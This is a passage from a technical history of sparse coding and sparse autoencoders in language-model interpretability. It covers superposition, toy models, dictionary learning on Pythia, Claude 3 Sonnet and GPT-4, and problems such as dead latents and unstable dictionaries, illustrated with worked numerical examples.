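Meanwhile, researchers studying image models were approaching the same method from a different problem. Barez and colleagues note that language and vision research were often treated as separate, even when the questions and techniques were similar. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began Circuits, a series of articles that described image-recognition networks as readable features connected by understandable algorithms. They examined units one at a time, much as Barlow's neuron doctrine would suggest.

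People could tell what many units detected. Nick Cammarata and colleagues wrote two articles about a handful of units that detect curves, and used seven kinds of evidence to confirm the units' function. Other units were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They admit that these might have something in common that people fail to see, but think it more likely that the network has combined separate features. They found such units especially common in language models.

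Rumelhart and Zipser's fourth unit had also covered two unrelated areas, because training had settled on a good division but not the best one. The Circuits researchers proposed a different cause, the *superposition hypothesis*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. If there are more features than units, they cannot all have their own unit, however well training works.

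### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can develop such a code. Its input x is a list of artificial features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back. The term b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important.

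When the network had two dimensions for five features, what it stored depended on how often each feature was absent. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

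Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot product is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two places apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the five outputs before the bias b is added are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a negative b can remove the two small positive ones. A negative b also lowers the correct value, but longer directions can partly make up for that.

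The code fails when certain features occur together. The first and third directions add up to 0.62 times the second, so when both features are active at strength 1, the network stores the same two numbers as when the second feature is active alone at strength 0.62. This is one of Földiák's "ghost" items, and full sparse inference would not help, because the second feature alone is the sparser explanation. Such errors become rarer as the features become sparser. With five features, two or more are active in 26 per cent of inputs when each is absent 80 per cent of the time, and in 8 per cent when each is absent 90 per cent. The word memory that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described in 1986 also depended on its elements of meaning being rare.

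The mathematics also explains why the network needs ReLU. Without it, the error is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature *i* and W_i its direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. For a linear network, the second always outweighs the gain from storing more features than there are dimensions. With ReLU, a negative overlap does no harm if only one feature is active, which explains why opposite pairs appear first. The overlaps W_j · W_i are the same quantities that set the inhibition between units in Olshausen and Field's network. The toy model has no such inhibition, so it can remove interference only with a threshold.

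Elhage and colleagues traced the idea of superposition in artificial networks to the work of Arora and colleagues on word senses. They called it closely related to distributed and population codes in neuroscience, and to compressed sensing, the mathematical study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. For the assumption that features are sparse, they cited "Why Sparseness?", a section of Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. Their own contribution was to demonstrate superposition in a network where the true features were known. They warned that the pentagon and similar shapes might be peculiar to the toy model, and that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

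The definition of a feature in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) also reflects the older work. The paper discusses several definitions and favors a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own unit. On this view, a real network is a noisy, compressed version of a larger, imagined network in which each feature has its own unit. A distributed code in the real network is then compatible with a local code in the imagined one, but the definition assumes that a list of such features exists.

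### Competition inside the model

Three months before the toy model, many of the same researchers had tried to prevent superposition during training. In *Softmax Linear Units* they replaced the function that turns each unit's total input into its activation with one that depends on all the units in the layer:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) give activations of about (2, 0, 2, 0), so the large values suppress the small ones. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while each value in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many units. Elhage and colleagues list lateral inhibition among the function's properties. Like the inhibition in Fukushima's Cognitron, it works by division and does not depend on what the competing units detect. This resemblance and the shared term do not establish that the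 design came from the older networks.

On its own, the change made units much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. To test interpretability, they spent one or two minutes per unit examining text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the unit came from. A unit passed if they judged that a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of units that passed rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent.

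The repair also undid much of the competition between units. Units affect one another only through the sum in the function's denominator, and LayerNorm ignores the scale of its input, so dividing every activation by that sum makes no difference to what the next layer receives. The function shrinks a feature spread thinly over many units, and LayerNorm then enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the new function made some features easier to see while possibly hiding others more deeply, which they regarded as moderate evidence for superposition. They later lost confidence in their measure too, because a unit can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. Yun and colleagues' labels have the same weakness.

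### Recovering planted features

The alternative was to let the model use superposition and separate the features afterwards. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the London company Conjecture, published an interim report on this approach. They made artificial activations by adding a few directions at a time from a known set, which contained more directions than the space had dimensions. They trained an autoencoder, with one wide hidden layer and an L1 penalty, to reproduce these activations. The learned dictionary closely matched the known directions if the layer was wide enough and the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

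Sharkey and colleagues described the problem as sparse coding and were surprised that such a simple method solved it. They published early so that others could start using the method, when they had only incomplete results from a small language model. Aharon and colleagues had run a similar test on K-SVD in 2006, but the autoencoder passed it without solving for each code. The test is fairly easy with random directions, since two of them in a 256-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.06. The features of a real model may overlap far more.

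### People who carried the ideas

Sparse coding passed from images to word vectors and then to a transformer partly through people who had worked on it for years, so citations alone don't fully show how it spread. Olshausen co-wrote Yun and colleagues' paper, which does not cite his papers with Field on sparse coding. Yubei Chen, who shared first authorship of the 2019 and 2021 papers, worked with Olshausen in Berkeley and by 2021 also with LeCun at Facebook.

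Trenton Bricken brought related ideas to Anthropic, the company that develops Claude and employed most of the researchers behind the toy model. Bricken's doctoral thesis at Harvard connects sparsity in brains with sparsity in artificial networks. It relates the attention mechanism of transformers to sparse distributed memory, a theory of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. In this theory, each memory activates a small fraction of a very large number of storage locations. Bricken then used the theory and the anatomy of the cerebellum to design a network that forgets less when it learns new tasks. The thesis also shows that adding noise during training leads networks to develop sparse codes, and it ends with work on Claude.

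Bricken is the first-named author of "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The title combines "superposition", the Circuits researchers' name for the problem, with "dictionary learning", the engineers' name for the method.

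## Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2023–2024

In the autumn of 2023, two groups published detailed studies of sparse autoencoders trained on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) studied Pythia, a family of small open models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that the group had trained at Anthropic. Both groups were working in parallel to undo superposition. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

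### The objective

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. Cunningham and colleagues mostly took these vectors from the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds its result to. Bricken and colleagues took them from the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that passes each token's vector through a set of ordinary units. Their transformer had 512 of these units. They ran it on 40 million stretches of text, sampled the vectors for 250 tokens from each, shuffled them, and trained their autoencoders on about eight billion of them.

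In the notation used earlier, their autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

and training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i z_i

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset c from the activations x, multiplies by the weights W, adds a constant b_i for each latent, and sets negative results to zero to give the latent activations z. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions in D, weighted by z, and restores the offset. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on z, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Backpropagation adjusts W, b, c and D together. Training needs no labels because the input is also the target.

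As in Olshausen and Field's network, lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations would lower the penalty without improving the code. Both groups prevented this by holding every direction to length 1. Anthropic's later autoencoders let the lengths vary but multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, so this trade no longer lowered the penalty.

An example with three latents in two dimensions illustrates the forward pass. The latents' directions are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), and c = 0. Their encoder weights are (1, −1.333), (0, 1.667) and (−1, 0), and b = −0.1 for each latent. The input is (1.4, 0.3), the first direction plus half of the second.

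1. Multiplying the input by the encoder weights gives 1, 0.5 and −1.4.
2. Adding b gives 0.9, 0.4 and −1.5, and ReLU turns the last into zero.
3. The decoder computes 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.22, 0.24).
4. The reconstruction misses by (0.18, 0.06), a squared error of 0.036. With λ = 0.4 the penalty is 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, and the loss is 0.556.

With b = 0, the latents would be 1 and 0.5 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be 0.6. Training therefore favours the version that underestimates both amounts.

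The encoder weights in this example differ from the dictionary directions. If they were the same, each latent would also respond to the other's direction, and the first two would come to 1.4 and 1.3 before adding b, which is far too much. The weights (1, −1.333) are at right angles to (0.8, 0.6), so the second direction cannot activate the first latent. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless used the same weights for the encoder and the dictionary, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the one that defines it. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, and found that latents with similar directions had encoder weights tilted apart, which reduced crosstalk. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its dictionary direction. The tilt partly replaces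 lateral inhibition, but it is fixed once training ends and can't depend on which other latents are active.

Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over more powerful sparse coding algorithms, several of which they had tried, and described its encoder as an amortised approximation to them. They preferred the autoencoder because it could handle billions of vectors and because they worried that an iterative solver might be "too strong". A solver might recover features that the transformer, which has nothing like a solver inside it, could not extract from its own activations. They thanked Bruno Olshausen, among others, for comments on the paper.

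### Labelling a latent and testing the label

The papers call latents "features", which assumes that each one corresponds to something the model represents. Researchers look for what that might be by examining the text on which a latent is active. Because there are thousands of latents, Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a method adapted from one that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. They measured each latent on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens and gave GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activations, from which it wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on each token of five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

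For example, GPT-4 described one of the first five latents in one of their dictionaries as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and this description scored 0.55. Two of the other descriptions were "Legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object", which could describe almost any sentence and scored −0.11.

A good description of when a latent is active does not show that the language model uses it. Researchers test this by intervention, changing the latent's amount from z_i to some chosen value v and letting the model continue from the altered activations:

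x′ = x + (v − z_i) d_i

Setting v to zero removes the latent's contribution, and setting it high forces the latent on. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, with no information about their effect on the model's output, so if an intervention changes the output as the label suggests, that is separate evidence for the label. Zhang and colleagues had similarly added the "female" element to "king".

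### Pythia models and a one-layer transformer

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents in Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream with principal components, independent components, random directions and the stream's individual units. They scored 150 directions of each kind per layer. The sparse latents scored far better in the early layers, but by layer 4 independent components did about as well, and in the final layer the latents' advantage had almost gone. Independent component analysis was slow to converge and got less data, so the comparison was not quite even. Scores also rose weakly with the kurtosis of a latent's activations, which Field had proposed as a measure for sparse codes in 1994.

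"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" tested interventions on Pythia-410M using sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The experiment replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", saved the latents from that run, and copied them into the original run a few at a time. Copying sparse latents moved the model's prediction toward the new name with fewer changes than copying principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit depended on sparsity and not just on the autoencoder's architecture.

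They also measured how much the dictionaries missed by replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40. As they varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out as the natural choice. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

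Unusually, the paper cites Fukushima's *Cognitron*, but only as the source of ReLU, Fukushima's function φ. It doesn't mention the competition between neighbouring units, which was the point of the Cognitron. For dictionary learning, it cites Olshausen and Field and the fast solver from Ng's group.

Before settling on autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues had kept trying to build transformers without superposition, including models in which only one unit was active at a time, the strictest competition possible. The units were still polysemantic, because a unit that responds to several features can give a lower loss than a unit that responds to one. Suppose four equally common features are each followed by a different token, and the model has one unit that is either on or off. If the unit responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise assigns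 equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to two of the features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Removing superposition is therefore not enough to give each unit one meaning, at least under the loss that language models use.

They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on their transformer and examined one with 4,096 most closely. One of its latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent was active. The share was 98 per cent when the latent was strongly active and 25 per cent when it was barely active. The most similar unit of the transformer responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so inspecting units one at a time would not have revealed the Arabic latent.

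To see whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers rated a random sample of latents and units without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activation, unlike those in the earlier tests of softmax linear units. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for units, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical unit. The exact medians are uncertain because they come from a single rater on the research team, but the gap is very wide.

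As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. The human rater preferred the latents from the real transformer, but the median automated score was higher for the scrambled one. Many of the scrambled model's latents responded to only one particular token, which made them trivial to describe. A high automated score can therefore reflect the text that went into a model rather than anything the model computes.

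The group took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. They also had no satisfactory measure of success, and wrote that to some extent they were "wandering in the dark".

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, though most of the latents in the largest were dead. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

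The latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer transformer. The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

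Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active for a misspelled variable in three programming languages and for division by zero, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing it on made Claude report an error in a correct program. Forcing it to a large negative value made Claude give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. This is a good test of the label because the two interventions had opposite effects, both expected of a latent that represents code errors.

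In a random sample of latents, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in an earlier layer, so the autoencoder was not just recovering individual units.

Some latents were active on text about deception, flattery, power-seeking or biological weapons, and several changed Claude's behaviour when forced on. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against overinterpreting this, because a model trained on many stories of betrayal will represent betrayal, and knowing about lies is different from telling them. They thought it more useful to ask when such latents become active.

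"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) acknowledges that its training loss was only a proxy for interpretability, and that the researchers had no way to tell whether they had balanced reconstruction error and sparsity well. They could check that a latent's strong activations fitted its label, but found it much harder to check that the latent responded whenever the concept was present. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding the rest with the methods available then would take more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

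They traced dictionary learning to Olshausen and Field, and noted in a footnote that the role of neurons had since been reversed. In the 1996 work, neurons were the sparse elements that explained pictures. In the language-model work, the activations of artificial neurons are the data to be explained, and researchers must infer a separate set of sparse elements. Barlow's expectation that a meaningful element should be a cell holds here only for the cells of a second network, which researchers add afterwards.

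### Shrinkage and the choice of winners

Templeton and colleagues also believed that the L1 penalty was doing significant harm. Suppose a single latent should have the amount a. Minimizing (a − z)² + λz gives

z = a − λ/2

so with λ = 0.4, an amount of 1 becomes 0.8 and an amount of 0.3 becomes 0.1. This *shrinkage* takes the same amount from every active latent, which hurts the weak ones most. Statisticians had known about it since the 1990s, and Olshausen and Field's network had it too.

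The penalty affects both which latents are active and how active they are, but only the first effect is wanted. In 2024 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two with a *gated* autoencoder, in which one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates how active they are. The penalty applies only to the first part. The same group then simplified the encoder with *JumpReLU*, which sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A small change in the threshold usually has no effect but occasionally changes a value abruptly, so learning the threshold by backpropagation requires an approximate gradient. The function had already appeared as TRec in 2014 and as JumpReLU in 2019, and in 2024 Glen Taggart proposed it for sparse autoencoders as ProLU.

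In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents for each token. They cited Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder as its source. They trained the autoencoder to minimize reconstruction error, with a separate term to revive dead latents. TopK is winner-take-all competition with k winners. As in competitive learning, a latent that loses does not learn from that input, except through the separate term. However, their short history of sparse coding starts with Mallat and Zhang in 1993, after most of the work on competitive networks.

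"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested directly for shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to push activations too low. The test kept the same latents active and solved for the activation values that best reconstructed the input, a refinement the paper traced to K-SVD among other methods. In the L1 autoencoder, the refined values tended to be higher than the originals, as expected if the penalty had shrunk the originals, while the TopK autoencoder showed no such tendency. Refinement closed only part of the gap in reconstruction accuracy between the two designs, which suggests that the L1 autoencoder had also chosen worse latents.

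TopK activates as many latents for a full stop as for a word rich in meaning. Spratling and Johnson had found the same fault in competitive networks with a fixed number of winners. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it would be better to fix the average number of latents per token. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda did so later in 2024 with *BatchTopK*, which pools the latents of all the tokens in a training batch and keeps the largest. The table applies four of these rules to two tokens with four latents each, with a threshold of 0.5 and k = 2. The ReLU row subtracts the threshold, as a negative b would.

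| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU | 2.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

In none of these rules does it matter whether two latents have similar directions. Two near duplicates can both win.

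### GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. In their tests on smaller dictionaries, TopK balanced accuracy and sparsity better than ReLU or ProLU and about as well as the gated design.

Bricken and colleagues had measured their dictionary against the effect of deleting the MLP's activations, and found that it recovered 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on the same kind of measure, but they considered the figure misleading, because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. They instead measured the loss in terms of training computation, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted only as well as a model trained with about 10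 per cent of GPT-4's computation.

Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better latents. Gao and colleagues noted that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation vector its own latent, but it would explain nothing. This is an extreme form of local code, with the faults Földiák had listed.

Gao and colleagues therefore added other tests. One checked whether any single latent could perform each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognizing a language or a sentiment. Larger dictionaries generally did better, though the test depends on researchers already knowing which features a model should have. Another test was for labels that are too broad. A latent that responds to "stop" only in "don't stop" and "can't stop" can get a high automated score with the label "stop", because the score depends more on covering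 the right cases than on excluding the wrong ones. Gao and colleagues warned that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. They also reported that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning, and hoped that more latents and training would help.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model but not how the model computed them. A *transcoder*, which Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda developed for language models in 2024, has the same encoder, decoder and penalty, but a different target. It receives the input x to an MLP and has to produce the MLP's output y:

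y ≈ D ReLU(Wx + b) + c

The wide, sparse layer then replaces the MLP, and researchers can use the weights to trace connections from one layer's latents to the next layer's.

Templeton and colleagues had described a further problem, that a model may spread one feature over several layers, so that no single layer contains all of it. Later in 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *crosscoder*, which reads several layers at once and reconstructs them all from one code:

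z = ReLU(Σ_l W_l x_l + b)

x_l ≈ D_l z + c_l

Here l numbers the layers. In 2021, Yun and colleagues also learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT, but each element had the same direction in every layer, and they coded each layer separately. A crosscoder's latent has one activation for all the layers and its own direction in each, so a feature can change direction as it passes through the model and still count as a single feature. If the x_l come from two different models instead of two layers, the same equations give a dictionary for comparing the models, in which some latents are shared and others contribute to only one model.

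## Old problems that returned: unused units, category size and unstable solutions

Newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately, but the dictionaries still had faults. Some latents never activated. Others changed meaning when the dictionary grew or when training began from different random weights, and some stayed off for inputs they should have detected. Competitive networks had shown versions of most of these faults by 1990, though the resemblance ranges from exact to superficial.

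### Latents that never activate

Dead latents can fill most of a dictionary. When Gao and colleagues took no steps to prevent them, up to 90 per cent of the latents died in a test on the small model GPT-2. Of the 34 million latents that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, only 12 million were alive. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead latents at 10 to 50 per cent in poorly tuned autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries twice as wide as Pythia's MLP layers, but sometimes had fewer live latents than the layer had units.

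A dead latent stays dead for much the same reason as a unit that never won under Rumelhart and Zipser's 1985 rule, which changed only the winner's weights. In a sparse autoencoder, backpropagation multiplies every correction to a latent's weights by either the latent's activation or the slope of its activation function. Both are zero while the latent is off, so no input can change the weights of a latent that is always off.

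However, units can switch off for different reasons. A competitive unit is off because another unit is closer to the input, while a ReLU latent is off because its own total is negative, regardless of the other latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls these relative and absolute activation. An L1 penalty can therefore push a latent below zero on every input even if no other latent has come to represent the same feature. With TopK, activation is relative again, so a latent can have a positive total for many inputs and still die because k others always have larger totals. It may recover if those others change, as a losing unit sometimes could in a competitive network, but such changes do not help a dead ReLU latent.

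Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by *resampling*. They periodically took latents that had not activated for many training steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The closest precedent is K-SVD, a 2006 algorithm that replaces a rarely used dictionary element with the example that the dictionary represents worst.

Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss instead. They counted a latent as dead once it had been inactive for about 10 million tokens. For each input, typically the 512 dead latents with the largest totals then had to reconstruct whatever the live latents had missed:

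loss = |x − x̂|² + α |e − ê|²

Here e = x − x̂ is the error left by the live latents, ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of that error, and α is usually 1/32. The extra term increased the computation needed for training by only about 10 per cent.

The small factor α is like leaky learning, where losing units learned at about a tenth of the winner's rate. But leaky learning moved losers toward the whole input, while the auxiliary loss moves dead latents toward the error that the live ones leave. Suppose the live units already reproduce two equally common inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), perfectly. A leaky loser drifts toward their average, (0.5, 0.5), where there is no data, which is the fault DeSieno had pointed out. Under the auxiliary loss, these two inputs leave no error, so they don't move the dead latent. If the live latents miss a rare third input, (−1, 0), the dead latent moves toward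 it. In effect, the auxiliary loss combines leaky learning's low rate for losers with the remainders that Mozer had used to train later stages.

DeSieno's conscience and Mozer's extra error term went further and pushed all the units to win equally often. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 32 active per token, equal use would make each latent active about once in every 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues waited roughly 2,400 times that long before intervening. A latent for something that appears once in a million tokens can survive under their rule, but the older methods would have pushed it toward a more common use. Barez and colleagues mention a stricter threshold, under which a latent active for fewer than one token in 10,000 may count as dead. Choosing any such threshold requires a guess about how rare a real concept can be.

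Starting weights also matter, as they did for Rumelhart and Zipser's dead units. Mozer noted that engineers working on vector quantization had ways to choose better starting points. Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its dictionary element, then let the two diverge. With this initialization and the auxiliary loss, only 7 per cent of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 were dead. By 2024 researchers could largely prevent dead latents, which had been a serious obstacle in 2023.

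### Bigger dictionaries and finer categories

With more live latents, a dictionary can draw finer distinctions. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a thesis that includes the 2023 study, gives the example of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. Two of these predicted more base64 but differed in their predictions about digits, and one of the three responded specifically to base64 that decodes into ordinary characters. Latents for words beginning with P split several times as the dictionaries grew.

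In *feature splitting*, a latent in a smaller dictionary divides into several more specific latents in a larger one. When researchers mapped the latents of three dictionaries so that similar ones lay close together, latents from the larger dictionaries clustered around those from the smaller ones. Splitting can be useful. Barez and colleagues imagine a latent for "bank" that divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a larger dictionary may also produce a latent that only detects the word "bank", whatever the context.

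Rumelhart and Zipser had found that the number of units in a cluster affected what it detected. With one set of letter pairs, four units detected whole pairs instead of single letters, so each letter category split in two. With the other set, two units detected the first letter and four detected the second. Those four categories were not subdivisions of the two, since a pair ending in C could begin with either A or B. Adding units can therefore make a classification finer or change its basis, and the term "splitting" describes the second effect poorly.

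In 2023 Bricken and colleagues suspected that there might be no correct number of features, but they also considered the more hopeful possibility that dictionaries of different sizes show the same true features at different resolutions. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further.

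Leask and colleagues first moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a test called stitching. Some of these latents could replace similar ones already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. The researchers then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. Many latents turned out to be combinations. One for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Large dictionaries therefore contain latents that are not basic. Leask and colleagues suggested either looking for canonical units by other means or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

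The pair detectors of 1985 were combinations too, since a unit for AB stands for "A first" and "B second". Only one unit could win in each of Rumelhart and Zipser's clusters, so a cluster of four units had to divide the inputs into four separate categories. A sparse autoencoder can activate several latents at once, so it could keep one latent for "scientist" and one for "Germany" and use any new latents for things it had missed.

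The loss explains why it often doesn't. If two features at right angles each have strength 1, and the L1 penalty has λ = 0.4, coding them with two latents gives a loss of 0.72, including the error due to shrinkage. A single latent for the combination gives 0.53, which reduces the loss by 0.19 each time the two occur together. A new latent for a missing feature of strength 1 reduces the loss from 1 to 0.36, a reduction of 0.64. The combination is the better use of a latent if it occurs more than about 3.3 times as often as the missing feature. Since some combinations are common and many features are rare, a growing dictionary can fill up with combinations while it is still far from complete. This would produce both of the results that Leask and colleagues found.

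Adding more latents cannot always separate a narrow category from a broader one. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active for two inputs, it is also active for every point on the line between them. The same is true of any set of latents that must all be active together. Suppose two poodles lie at positions 1 and 3 on a line and a terrier lies at 2. Any ReLU latents that are active for both poodles are also active for the terrier. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this limit and conclude that splitting latents does not always resolve mixed meanings, especially when categories form a hierarchy. The proof does not cover TopK, where a latent's active region can consist of several separate pieces.

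### Different dictionaries from different starts

Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different latents. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different random weights and found that latents from one had close counterparts in the other far more often than ordinary units did. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose later kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the random seed used to train the autoencoder. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

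These findings are compatible because latents can be much more reproducible than ordinary units and still mostly fail to recur. Barez and colleagues report that the overlap is often below half. Frequent latents with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary, though the broader groups they belong to may be more consistent.

Rumelhart and Zipser's units also depended on their starting weights. A cluster of two units, for example, divided the same grid differently from run to run. Rumelhart and Zipser found that strongly structured patterns gave stable classifications and weakly structured ones did not, which resembles the difference between clear and obscure latents. Unlike people who study language models, they considered the variety useful, because several clusters that divided the same inputs differently could together locate a pattern more precisely than one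 could. The variety is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to name the parts of a model, because two equally good dictionaries may give different lists of parts.

Grossberg's conditions for stability concern whether a pattern eventually stays with one unit as learning continues. They do not guarantee that a network with different starting weights would assign the patterns in the same way. A sparse autoencoder's latents are stable in the simplest sense, because its weights stop changing when training ends, but a second run may learn different latents.

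The overlap could be this low even if every latent were a true feature. If a layer contained 437,000 equally useful features and each autoencoder found a random 131,000 of them, two runs would share 30 per cent of their latents. Real features are not equally useful, and autoencoders should find the most common ones every time, which fits the pattern that Barez and colleagues describe. But the consistency of broad groups suggests that autoencoders also divide the same material in different ways, as the clusters divided the grid. Both causes may contribute to the low overlap, which is not enough on its own to distinguish them.

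The mathematical guarantees for a unique dictionary require its directions to overlap little, and Barez and colleagues think high overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. They describe a possible solution by Miller and colleagues (2026), who train the language model further together with its autoencoder while pushing the dictionary directions toward right angles. This makes the code for each activation unique, but only by changing the model the researchers wanted to understand. Strictly enforcing right angles would also limit the dictionary to at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

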